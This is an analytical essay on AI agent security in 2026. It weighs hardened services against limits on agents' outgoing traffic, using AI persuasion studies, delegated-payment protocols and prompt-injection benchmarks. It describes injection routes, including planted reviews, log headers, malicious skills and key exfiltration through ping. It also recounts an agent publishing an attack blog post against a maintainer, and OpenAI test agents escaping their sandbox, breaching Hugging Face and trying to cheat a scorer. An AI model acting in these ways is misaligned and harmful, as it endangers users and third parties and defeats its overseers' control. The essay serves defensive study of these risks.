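The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. It narrowed the gap, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

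The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

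This finding suggests that a messaging platform could cap the length and speed of messages from automated accounts as a defence that doesn't require judging anyone's intentions. Under the cap, an agent would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater and could hold thousands of conversations at once. The platform would also need to know which accounts are automated.

The participants mostly couldn't check each claim and reject the false ones, as a hardened service does with its inputs. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the participant's sense that the persuader had lied.

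The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. The canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for the same charity.

In a follow-up in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This is reassuring about lasting changes in public opinion, but less so about an agent that needs someone to act only once, such as a clerk who is persuaded to approve a bank transfer and regrets it days later.

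The study is weaker evidence about theft or sabotage than about politics. The participants had signed up for paid research and had nothing to lose by changing their minds. Giving 21 pence to a famous charity is also very different from giving someone a password, which many employees are trained not to do. And since the researchers instructed the models to persuade, the results measure how well the models can persuade people, not how inclined they are to try.

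### The matplotlib maintainer

The best-known case of an agent apparently pressuring a stranger on its own initiative dates from February 2026. Willison (2026) describes how a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a popular charting library, in response to a request the project had labelled as a good first task. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code. According to a Register article summarised in the AI Incident Database, he cited a requirement that contributions come from people. The agent behind the account, MJ Rathbun, then published a long blog post attacking him for prejudice and linked to it in the discussion.

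Every request in this episode was valid. The agent proposed the code, commented and published its blog through GitHub's ordinary command-line tool. Matplotlib's defences worked, in that a person applied the project's rule. The harm came from a later request to publish a web page, which the project did not control. To block that page in advance, GitHub would have had to know that the accusations were unfair.

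The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reproduces the operator's account of a "social experiment" in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The operator ran the agent on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts to keep their personal data from leaking, which protected the operator but not Shambaugh. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

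The agent's instructions were to have strong opinions and not to back down when it was right. They were in plain English and contained none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The operator says they never asked for the attack or saw the post before it appeared, and that when they heard of a comment, they usually told the agent to answer it without asking them.

The agent may not have acted alone. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that it did, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was only pretending to be an agent. The timing suggests autonomy, since the code, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the research and writing came too fast for a person. But nobody can verify the anonymous operator's story, and the operator left the agent running for six days after the post. A reader commenting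 on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objects that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt.

Whether the idea came from the agent or its operator matters a great deal for estimating how often agents act against people on their own initiative, though one case couldn't settle that question. It matters much less for the harmlessness premise, because GitHub would have received and accepted the same requests either way.

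### Two meanings of "malicious input"

The five cases show that the plan to make services safe against every malicious input is ambiguous, because "malicious input" can mean either an exploit or any request that does harm.

If the term means an exploit, the hardening premise is hard to satisfy but clear, because it concerns only whether services follow their specifications. The harmlessness premise then fails, because the harm in all five cases can be done without an exploit.

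If it means any harmful request, the harmlessness premise is true almost by definition, because an agent can do no harm by sending requests if every harmful one fails. But for the hardening premise to hold, services must then recognise harm in requests that break none of their rules, which often means working out what someone intended. The argument looks strong only if a reader thinks of exploits when judging whether services can be hardened, and of all harmful requests when judging whether hardening is enough.

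Better engineering can't remove the problem when a harmful request looks exactly like a harmless one. A service's response can depend only on what it receives and what it has stored. Suppose the owner of the photo store tells an agent on Monday to delete everything, and on Tuesday the agent sends the same request against the owner's wishes. If the store's records are the same on both days, it can't tell the two requests apart, so any fixed rule gets one of them wrong. A language model that read every request would do no better, because it would have the same information both times. The store could refuse all unusual deletions, but it would then raise false alarms, as any filter that estimates harm does.

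The solution is to attach a record of what the owner approved to each request, so that the service can tell Monday's request from Tuesday's. The service's specification can then include the rule "do only what the owner approved." Breaking that rule becomes an exploit, which ordinary hardening can address. This is the strongest reply available to defenders of the harmlessness premise.

### Services that check delegated authority

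The reply builds on zero trust, the practice of checking every request wherever it comes from. Older company networks checked people at the edge and trusted whatever was already inside. When an agent makes a request, the service also has to establish which agent it is, whom it is acting for, and what that person has allowed.

An agent can prove its identity with a pair of keys. It signs each request with a private key, which it keeps secret, and the service verifies the signature with the matching public key, which anyone may have. By contrast, a user has to reveal a password to use it, so anyone who sees it can reuse it.

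The owner's permission is a short document that names the agent's public key, lists what the agent may do, and carries the owner's own signature. A service that receives a request along with this permission accepts it only if all of the following hold:

- The owner's signature on the permission is genuine, and the agent's signature on the request matches the key that the permission names.
- The permission covers this action on this target.
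- The request keeps the agent within its limits on spending and on the number of requests.
- The permission hasn't expired, and the owner hasn't revoked it.

To run these checks, the service needs working cryptography, a clock and a record of what the agent has already done, but it doesn't need to judge intentions.

The limits matter because an agent can act faster than its owner can react. Suppose a permission allows payments of up to $200 each, at most 10 an hour. If the agent starts misusing it and the owner revokes it five hours later, the agent may already have spent $10,000. A total budget of $500 would cap the loss at that amount, however long the owner took to notice. A short lifetime, such as an hour, also limits the loss because the permission expires even if nobody revokes it.

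Tang and Saadé would also make authorisation depend on the agent's behaviour and other signs of risk as it works. That could catch misuse within fixed limits, but it would bring back the uncertain judgements that those limits avoid.

### One purchase, step by step

Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which applies these ideas to shopping. It uses signed permissions called mandates, one for what the agent may buy and another for how it may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats any agent that uses a language model as a potential attacker, and requires ordinary, predictable code to do all the checking.

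Suppose a user wants headphones from a particular shop for no more than $200, and won't be present when the agent buys them. The steps below follow AP2's *Flow Examples*, and the figures come from the sample in AP2's *Payment Mandate*.

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate names the shop and the headphones. The payment mandate sets a maximum of $200, names the shop as the only payee and expires in an hour.
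2. A trusted screen, which no language model controls, displays these limits. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the screen's software signs both mandates. They include the agent's public key, so another agent that steals them can't use them.
3. The agent fills a basket at the shop. The shop returns a signed checkout with a price of $199.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this exact checkout. Each contains a hash of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the basket or the price.
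5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, such as the company behind the user's digital wallet. The provider checks the signatures, the payee, the amount and the expiry time, then issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop compares them with the basket and with the user's limits, and starts the payment.
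7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout, and receipts go back to the other parties.

If the agent tries to spend $250 or pay a different shop, the credential provider refuses at step 5. If it swaps the headphones for a gift card after the shop has signed the checkout, the hash no longer matches. Both cases support the harmlessness premise, because the receiving side stops a harmful request without guessing at the agent's motives.

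AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes some human checks. A shop that is unsure it can meet the request can make the user return to confirm the purchase, and the card's issuer can challenge the payment. In a later dispute, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what each party approved.

To stop an agent using one mandate for several purchases, the AP2 specification forbids it to present another open mandate until it receives a rejection for the previous one. A misaligned agent could ignore that rule, so the credential provider must keep its own record of which mandates the agent has used. AP2 already calls for such tracking when a mandate allows repeat payments within a budget.

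The units are also confusing. The payment specification defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, so the sample mandate gives $200 as 20000. But another example in the same document gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. Software that confused cents with dollars would set the limit 100 times too high or too low. Drafts often contain such slips, but this one matters because the limit is the main protection.

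The scheme's most important weakness is that the agent drafts the limits and the user only approves them. An agent trying to get looser limits could propose a maximum of $2,000 and give the user a good reason for it before the approval step. The trusted screen would display the true figure, so the agent couldn't hide it, but the scheme's security would still depend on the user's judgement after hearing a persuasive argument.

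### What exists in late 2026

Services have long been able to grant limited access. OAuth, the standard behind many "connect your account" buttons, lets a user give an outside program an expiring token that the user can revoke. But its permissions are often broad, such as sending any email from an account. Newer schemes aim to attach the details of a single task to the permission, and most of them concern payments.

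By late 2026, standards for proving whom an agent acts for and what that person approved were mostly drafts and early deployments. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that in April the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind password-free logins, announced two groups to write standards for agents. One group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, covers how agents prove whom they act for, and the other, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, covers payments. Google gave the payments group its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), and Mastercard gave it Verifiable Intent, which records what a user approved in a form that shops and banks can check for themselves. Kaushik, the Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that today's payment systems assume a human is present at checkout and offer limited support for delegating authority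 to software.

In October, EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, was still developing a way for shops, banks and card networks to share what a customer had authorised. They don't routinely share this information today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) describes another attempt to make competing schemes work together.

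Outside payments, the US standards agency NIST has published a draft concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). This is an early step, well before a standard that services could adopt. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for Galluzzo's talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The talk was to set out NIST's next steps in November.

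Some products are already in use. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that Shopify's checkout service, Shop Pay, uses Mastercard's Agent Pay, which verifies that the buyer has authorised the agent. But Mastercard's chief executive said the market was in its "early days", with volumes not yet significant, and called the current arrangements a patchwork. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports that Visa released a new version of its wallet for agents in November. That month Visa also extended a programme in which more than 140 participants test payments by agents, according to a press release in Business News This Week's *Visa Advances Global Agentic Commerce*. In July, *AP2*, a guide by the software company Lumar, described adoption of AP2 as "early pilots".

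These companies expect to earn money from agents' purchases, so their announcements are better evidence of investment than of security. None of them reports how often the checks have stopped a misbehaving agent.

### What would still get through

If every service adopts such checks and they work, the problem of the leaked password is mostly solved, provided the services also stop accepting passwords. If a service accepts both methods, an agent will use the weaker one. Someone could still steal an agent's private key, but the thief could do only what the permission allows, and only until it expires.

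Limiting an agent's permission limits the harm it can do by misusing that permission. The agent in the example can still buy headphones the user won't like, and lose them up to $200. One user can tolerate that risk, but the limit applies to each user separately, and many people may use the same model. If a million of them each allow it $200 and it goes wrong for all of them at once, the total at risk is $200 million. The payment network could notice such a pattern even if no single shop did.

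Open-ended work is harder to limit. Someone who asks an agent to sort out the paperwork after a parent's death can't list in advance every account it will need to close. A narrow permission would keep interrupting the work, but a broad one would let the agent close the wrong account. An allowlist of destinations has the same trade-off, though the bank, unlike a filter on the agent's side, has a record of which accounts exist.

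Agents also pass work to other agents, which makes it harder to trace a request back to the person who approved it. Tang and Saadé want records of how authority passes from one agent to the next. The current version of AP2 does not cover the transfer of mandates between agents.

Securing services mostly does not stop deception. MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to blog and to respond to comments as it liked. A signed permission would have allowed the agent to publish posts and leave comments, so the attack on Shambaugh would have passed every check. Agent identity would still have let Shambaugh find out afterwards who was responsible, and it might have made the operator more careful. Hackenburg and colleagues expect login and verification checks to keep persuasive AI from reaching some of its targets, but that protects only people whose messaging services turn strangers away. It does not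 help police tip lines, journalists or free-software projects, which have to hear from strangers.

Rate limits can deal with overload if it is hard for one person to get many identities. A service that allows each agent 10 requests a minute can still face 5,000 a minute from someone with 500 agents. To prevent this, the service would have to verify the person or company behind every agent and apply the limit to them, which would exclude anonymous users. Services could also charge for requests. A reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested that projects charge agents about $100 for each proposed change. At that price, the senders of the 200 weekly changes would pay $20,000 a week. Another reader wondered whether a determined agent would extort the money from someone. The fee would also encourage agents to pose as people, and fees or limits at one project don't protect volunteers who divide their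 time among many.

A willing recipient has no reason to check whether an agent has permission to make a request. The criminal who buys a stolen database doesn't care whether the agent's owner approved the sale, and a seller of computing power may prefer not to know. A card network could refuse to carry the payment, but the two sides can use another method, such as cryptocurrency. Checks at the service that held the data might have prevented the theft, but once the agent has the data, only a control on the agent's side can stop the request from reaching the buyer.

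## Agents taken over by what they read

Developers have made agents much harder to take over through the text they read, but persistent attackers still succeed too often for a deployer to rely on the model alone. The strongest defences don't depend on the model's judgement and work partly by restricting what the agent can send. Securing the agent can therefore justify loosening the limits on its outgoing traffic, but not removing them.

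In a prompt injection, the attack travels from the service to the agent, so the endpoint that needs securing is the agent.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Suppose a library's website asks for an author's name and pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name may be able to delete the catalogue. Programmers prevent this with prepared statements, where the website sends the database a command with a gap, then sends the visitor's text separately. The database treats that text only as a value for the gap. This works for any text because the database's language has a grammar that fixes which part is the command.

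A language model has no such gap between instructions and data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, explains that a model receives trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single stream of tokens, the small pieces of text it processes. A developer can put markers around the untrusted data and train the model to ignore any instructions inside them. But the markers are tokens too, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow those instructions.

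A recogniser that rejects malformed files can't reject injections, because an injection can be an ordinary sentence. In an email, "Send the invoice to this address" is data if the user wants a summary, but may be an instruction worth following if the user asked the agent to deal with the email. Agents often need to follow instructions they find, such as those in a tool's manual, so forbidding them to obey anything in the data would make them much less useful.

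Repairs are also more reliable against SQL injection than against prompt injection. Once a programmer uses a prepared statement to handle a form's input, SQL injection through that form always fails, whereas training a model against prompt injection only makes the attack less likely to succeed.

### How a flawless website carries an attack

An online shop with no exploitable flaws can still pass on a prompt injection. Suppose someone posts a kettle review that tells any AI assistant reading it to change the delivery address on the user's account. A well-built shop ensures that browsers display the review as text and never run it as code. Its specification requires nothing more, but an agent comparing kettles will still read the instruction.

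Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested injections in places such as reviews, messages, advertisements and code comments. The shop could delete reviews that contain instructions, but that would also remove many honest reviews that tell readers to descale the kettle before using it.

Attackers can even reach an agent through a server's logs. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, a technical director at the security company Check Point describes a firm that used agents to search its logs for attacks. Some web request headers accept free text, and intruders used them to tell the agent to stop logging their address for ten minutes, which it did. The director didn't name the firm, and Check Point sells protection against such attacks, but the method requires no flaw in the web server, which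 only has to record what it receives.

Add-ons for agents can carry injections too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the vendor Ox Security studied 542,207 open-source components, including agent skills, which are packages of instructions that teach an agent a task. Of the skills it flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or similar manipulation. None ran code on installation, so a scanner that looks only for malicious code that runs at that point would have missed them. The 26% is a share of the flagged skills, so it doesn't show how common such attacks are overall.

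### How often attacks succeed

The success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets and whether the attacker can adapt to the model. In a public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. About 3.2% succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in line with attempts for every model, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. They had an advantage over most real attackers because they could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. But they usually had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack.

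Newer models have done better in their developers' own tests. Anthropic's July 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5 covers coding, browsing and other settings. It also includes a set of fixed attacks from the security firm Gray Swan, which Anthropic also ran against other companies' models.

Two tests used attackers that adapted their attacks to the target. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) allowed up to 64 attempts on each browsing task. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) used 16 attacking agents in eight teams. The agents shared notes and could see one another's best attempts.

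| Test | Target | Attempts per scenario | Attacker adapted? | Scenarios with a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Gray Swan's attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | No | 2.0% |
| Anthropic, Gray Swan's attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | No | 20.0% |
| Anthropic, coding | Claude Opus 5 | 200 | To earlier models | 13 of 40 |
| Anthropic, coding | Claude Opus 5 with checks on incoming text | 200 | To earlier models | 4 of 40 |
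| Anthropic, browsing | Claude Opus 5 | 10 | Yes | 11 of 129 |
| Anthropic, browsing | Claude Opus 5 with checks on incoming text and outgoing actions | 10 | Yes | 0 of 129 |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 64 | Yes | 31% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | GPT-5.5 | 64 | Yes | 65% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | Yes | 34% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 320 | Yes | 99% |

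Opus 5 was a large improvement on Claude Opus 4.8, from two months earlier, which fell to attacks in 81 of the 129 browsing scenarios without added checks. With both checks on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded, and The Decoder covered the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But no failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, even if attackers use scenarios like those in the test. The result also depended partly on a program that blocks dangerous actions before they leave the agent. That program is a traffic filter, so the result is not evidence that a secured agent can do without one.

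Anthropic found successful attacks on Sonnet 5 in 9 of 129 browsing scenarios (7%), while *BrowseSafe++* reported a rate of 31%. The difference is partly due to what counted as success. When an attack had to change something in an application, and not just the agent's answer, the *BrowseSafe++* rate was 7.9%, close to Anthropic's figure even though the attacker had 64 attempts instead of 10.

The DeepMind results give the best reason for caution. Weaker Gemini models almost never succeeded in attacking Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, so a developer who tested it only with those models would have judged it nearly immune. But Argon was also the strongest attacker, and against another copy of itself it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320. It was better than the weaker models at making the action the attacker wanted look like a necessary step in the user's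 task.

Those figures probably overstate the danger to Google's customers. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defences outside the model, and the attacker's goals were harmless, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the agent booked a tutor. A model that accepts such a request might still refuse to steal passwords. The researchers reply that attackers could build a harmful act out of harmless-looking steps.

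Add-on defences can also fail when attackers adapt to them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested defences against attacks that the agent sees on the screen. Adapted attacks compromised agents about 92% of the time on average. One defence, SnapGuard, let through 15.9% of the original attacks on a browser agent and 80.6% of the adapted ones.

Developers also report different things, so buyers can't easily compare their agents. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks through connectors to other services. OpenAI later added results for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, but attacks arriving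 through tools and outside content, which are mostly what an agent on the open internet faces, worked more often.

### What a 1% success rate means

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 10%, the developer would have to cut the success rate per attempt to about 0.1%.

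Real attempts aren't independent, because some situations are much easier to attack than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with 10 and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with 10 and 99% with 100. (The 63% matches the figure above by coincidence.)

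Opus 5's results in Anthropic's test of computer use are even more uneven. Without added checks, about 0.54% of 2,800 attack attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. About 1 attempt in 13 worked in that scenario, while all 200 attempts failed in each of the other 13. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a particular user, who may be in a situation like the weak one.

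An attacker can reach many agents with one comment on a popular page, rather than targeting the same agent repeatedly. If 100,000 agents read the comment and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of compromised agents is 1,000, whether or not their failures are independent.

### Fixing the plan first

A developer can rely less on the model's judgement by having the model plan before it reads anything untrusted. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the plumber's latest invoice to their accountant. Given only this request, the model writes a short program that finds the plumber's latest email, extracts the invoice and sends it to the accountant's address in the user's contacts. Ordinary software then runs the program. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the instruction has no effect because the program has no such step.

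CaMeL, a design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, turns the user's request into code in a restricted language, then runs that code in an interpreter that tracks where each piece of data came from, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The protection doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues reported in 2025 that an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes email, banking and travel, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

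That drawback is modest, but it would probably be greater for open-ended work. An agent told to "do whatever the plumber's email asks" can't plan the task without reading the email. Research has the same problem, since each page affects which page the agent should read next.

A fixed plan can also run correctly on false data. If an agent plans to pay the account listed on an invoice, and the invoice lists a fraudster's account, the agent will pay the fraudster. An outsider can therefore choose where the money goes without the agent obeying any injected instruction.

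### Tracking where data may go

Data tracking addresses part of this problem by labeling each piece of data with its source and applying rules about where the data may go. For example, a rule could stop the agent from sending money to an account number that came from an email unless the user confirms it. Microsoft's FIDES uses such tracking to block prompt injection with fixed rules, according to PYMNTS.

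Labelling an agent's data is difficult because a language model mixes everything it reads. Suppose an agent reads a user's medical record and then a clinic's web page. Anything it writes afterwards may draw on both, so the system has to label all of it as private and untrusted. A rule against sending private data to an address from an untrusted source would then stop the agent from writing to the clinic at the address on the clinic's own page. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this problem "label explosion" and describes it as unsolved. The system can allow exceptions, such as asking the user to approve the clinic's address, but attackers can try to exploit every exception.

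Rules enforced outside the model have held up in at least one test against an adapted attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) examined Progent, which uses such rules to control an agent's tool calls. Standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adapted ones 2.6%. Since the adapted attacks did worse, they probably weren't adapted well, and the researchers warn that they used one weak attack against one weak model. The result is encouraging, but it can't be compared directly with the much higher attack success rates in tests of model-based defences.

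### Private data, untrusted text and outside communication

The simplest defence outside the model is to deny any one agent the combination of private data, untrusted text and outside communication, which Wang and Zheng's sandbox splits across stages. Some practitioners call this the "lethal trifecta". An attacker needs untrusted text to instruct the agent, private data to steal, and outside communication to receive it.

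A deployer can remove any one of the three. The agent can browse while logged out of the user's accounts, so it has little private data to leak. It can be limited to reading email from trusted senders. Or it can read everything but send messages only to recipients on an allowlist. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such restrictions may make agents less useful, though it doesn't estimate how many tasks would be lost. Booking a restaurant table for someone with an allergy, for example, needs all three, because the agent has to know about the allergy, read the restaurant's page and send the booking.

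Deployers can also easily overlook a way for an agent to send data out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code in which text hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and then use "ping", a command that checks whether a machine is reachable. Anthropic had mistakenly let that command run without the user's approval. Ping looks up a machine's name before contacting it, so a key placed in the name reached the attacker's server as part of the lookup. To close such routes, a deployer has to control the agent's outgoing traffic below the level of individual commands.

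The rule mainly defends against data theft. An agent that can read untrusted text and change private files can still obey an instruction to delete them, even if it can't send anything out, so the deployer also has to limit its permissions.

### Whether attackers will always get through

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data "will always be evaded by persistent attackers". The conjecture is unproven but based on experience. Researchers repeatedly broke similar defences for image-recognition models, and Kurakin and colleagues recount that in 2025 adaptive attacks raised success rates against 12 defences for language models from nearly zero to over 90%. A more general reason to expect such failures is that what counts as an instruction depends on context and on what the user meant, so nobody can write down a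 complete test for the model to pass.

The first argument against the conjecture is the speed of recent progress. OpenAI trained an attacking model through self-play, in which the attacker and the defending model improve against each other, and then used it to strengthen GPT-5.6. *GPT-Red* (2026) argues that robustness improves when developers scale up the attacker's search, the self-play training and the safety-training environments together. If so, a developer that spends enough might stay ahead of most attackers.

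However, Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Zorz warns that a larger collection of attacks may contain the same one many times over.

A better objection is that "always" and "persistent" make the conjecture too easy to satisfy. A defence that failed once in a billion attempts would still fail eventually, but few users would have reason to worry about it. Anyone with unlimited guesses could also find a password, so services limit the number of guesses. Anthropic points out that real attackers don't know exactly how a target is set up, and that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection.

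Limiting the number of attempts works less well for agents, because attackers can practise in private. Someone who wants to attack users of a commercial agent can often buy the same product, try thousands of injections on a test account and publish only the one that works. The test account won't contain the victim's emails or instructions, so the attack may not transfer perfectly, but the victim's provider may see only one attempt.

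The conjecture may be false, but that alone wouldn't make it safe to remove the limits on outgoing traffic. A model would also have to resist attackers stronger than those available when its developer tested it, and Argon's success against its own copy is evidence that this is hard. Every agent with unfiltered access would need the same resistance, including those built on the open-weight models that were successfully attacked in 99% of scenarios.

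Systems outside the model have their own weakness, because someone has to write their rules. If a user says "share only what the restaurant needs", the system has to turn that into an exact policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that current designs usually leave this translation to a language model without checking the result. The system may therefore reliably enforce the wrong policy.

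### Why the limits on outgoing traffic remain

Outgoing limits still work better with a more resistant agent, because fewer attacks reach them. Suppose 1% of injections take over an agent, and the limits stop 90% of the harmful requests that follow. If the two defences fail independently, 0.1% of injections do harm. An attacker who can test against both at once may do better. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attacks got past a model and its guard together. A fixed rule about destinations is harder to defeat this way than another model's judgement, because persuasive wording doesn't affect it.

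The deployer can also match the limits to what the agent can access. An agent with no private data and no login can read widely with little risk of leaking anything, though it can still send harmful requests to others. An agent with access to a company's customer files needs a short list of permitted recipients, however well its model did in tests.

Defences against injection do very little to stop an agent that is misaligned without an outsider's influence. Training a model to ignore instructions on web pages doesn't help if the harmful aim didn't come from a web page. Fixing the plan in advance doesn't help either, because the misaligned model writes the plan and the software runs it as trusted code. Taking away untrusted text still leaves the agent with private data and a way to send it out, so it can still leak that data. No outside attacker was directing the agents that broke into Hugging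 Face, so there was no injection to block.

Some of the same mechanisms can restrain a misaligned agent if someone other than the agent sets the rules. A rule against sending customer files outside the company applies whether the idea came from a web page or from the model itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that such rules should work regardless of why an agent attempts a forbidden action. But this rule limits outgoing traffic, and the proposal to rely on secure services would remove such limits.

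## The incidents of 2026 as test cases

Tighter limits on agents' traffic would have prevented every major incident of 2026 in which a developer's or tester's agents reached outside systems, while better-secured services would have prevented some of them. These incidents seem to favour filtering, though nearly all of the agents were in laboratory tests, where they could have done without most of the internet. The services that suffered real damage also had weaknesses that their operators knew how to fix.

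### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Their sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but OpenAI's internal package mirror did, so the limit on the agents' traffic depended on the mirror's security. The mirror ran Artifactory, a program made by JFrog.

The limit had failed well before July. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on the mirror in May, and by 26 May some had exploited a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

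On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the mirror, and responders then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the mirror, withdrew the login the agents had shared, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could make. Testing resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw.

This is some of the best evidence against the hardening premise. A well-funded company had just repaired one service that it ran itself, and the repair held for about a day. But the repair was hurried and dealt mainly with flaws the agents had already used. A team with more time could have searched the program for others. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that JFrog's later release listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI.

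Once online, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset on the company's site. Agents used these logins and flaws in the software that processes users' datasets to run code on 41 production workers, the programs that do this processing. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one worker to having administrator or similar access across several clusters of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

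The damage was small given how much access the agents had. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with security tests. The agents gained write access to source code, but none of their changes reached a release.

The agents' narrow aims probably limited the damage more than Hugging Face's defences did. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. According to the fuller account in Greenblatt's summary of an independent investigation, they found a way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. OpenAI says its scorer never made the check they were guarding against, so the intrusion didn't improve their scores. An intruder who wanted to cause damage could have done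 much more harm with the same access.

### Why the breach spread

Mistakes in granting access did more to spread the breach than flaws in code. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* identifies three such mistakes. An account shared by internal systems had administrator rights because of a setup error, a key for signing logins was stored where a compromised program could read it, and a key to the company's private network was on a processing machine. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends familiar remedies, such as narrow permissions and credentials that expire quickly.

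OpenAI says its agents showed they could attack "hardened production environments". TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that Hugging Face considered the weaknesses familiar ones that a capable human could have found, and thought the agents differed mainly in speed and scale. Hugging Face's description seems more accurate, given the three mistakes. It also gives more support to the hardening premise, although Hugging Face made those mistakes despite having a security team and an AI system watching its logs.

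Some security barriers worked. One agent using GPT-5.6 Sol took over a worker and tried to read secrets belonging to the wider cluster, but the cluster denied it access. Agents also took over a customer's program on Modal, a cloud computing service, and Modal says they never broke out of that customer's container. But the agents still used the container's internet connection to attack Hugging Face. Limits on the container's outgoing traffic might have prevented that attack.

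### Filters on the receiving side

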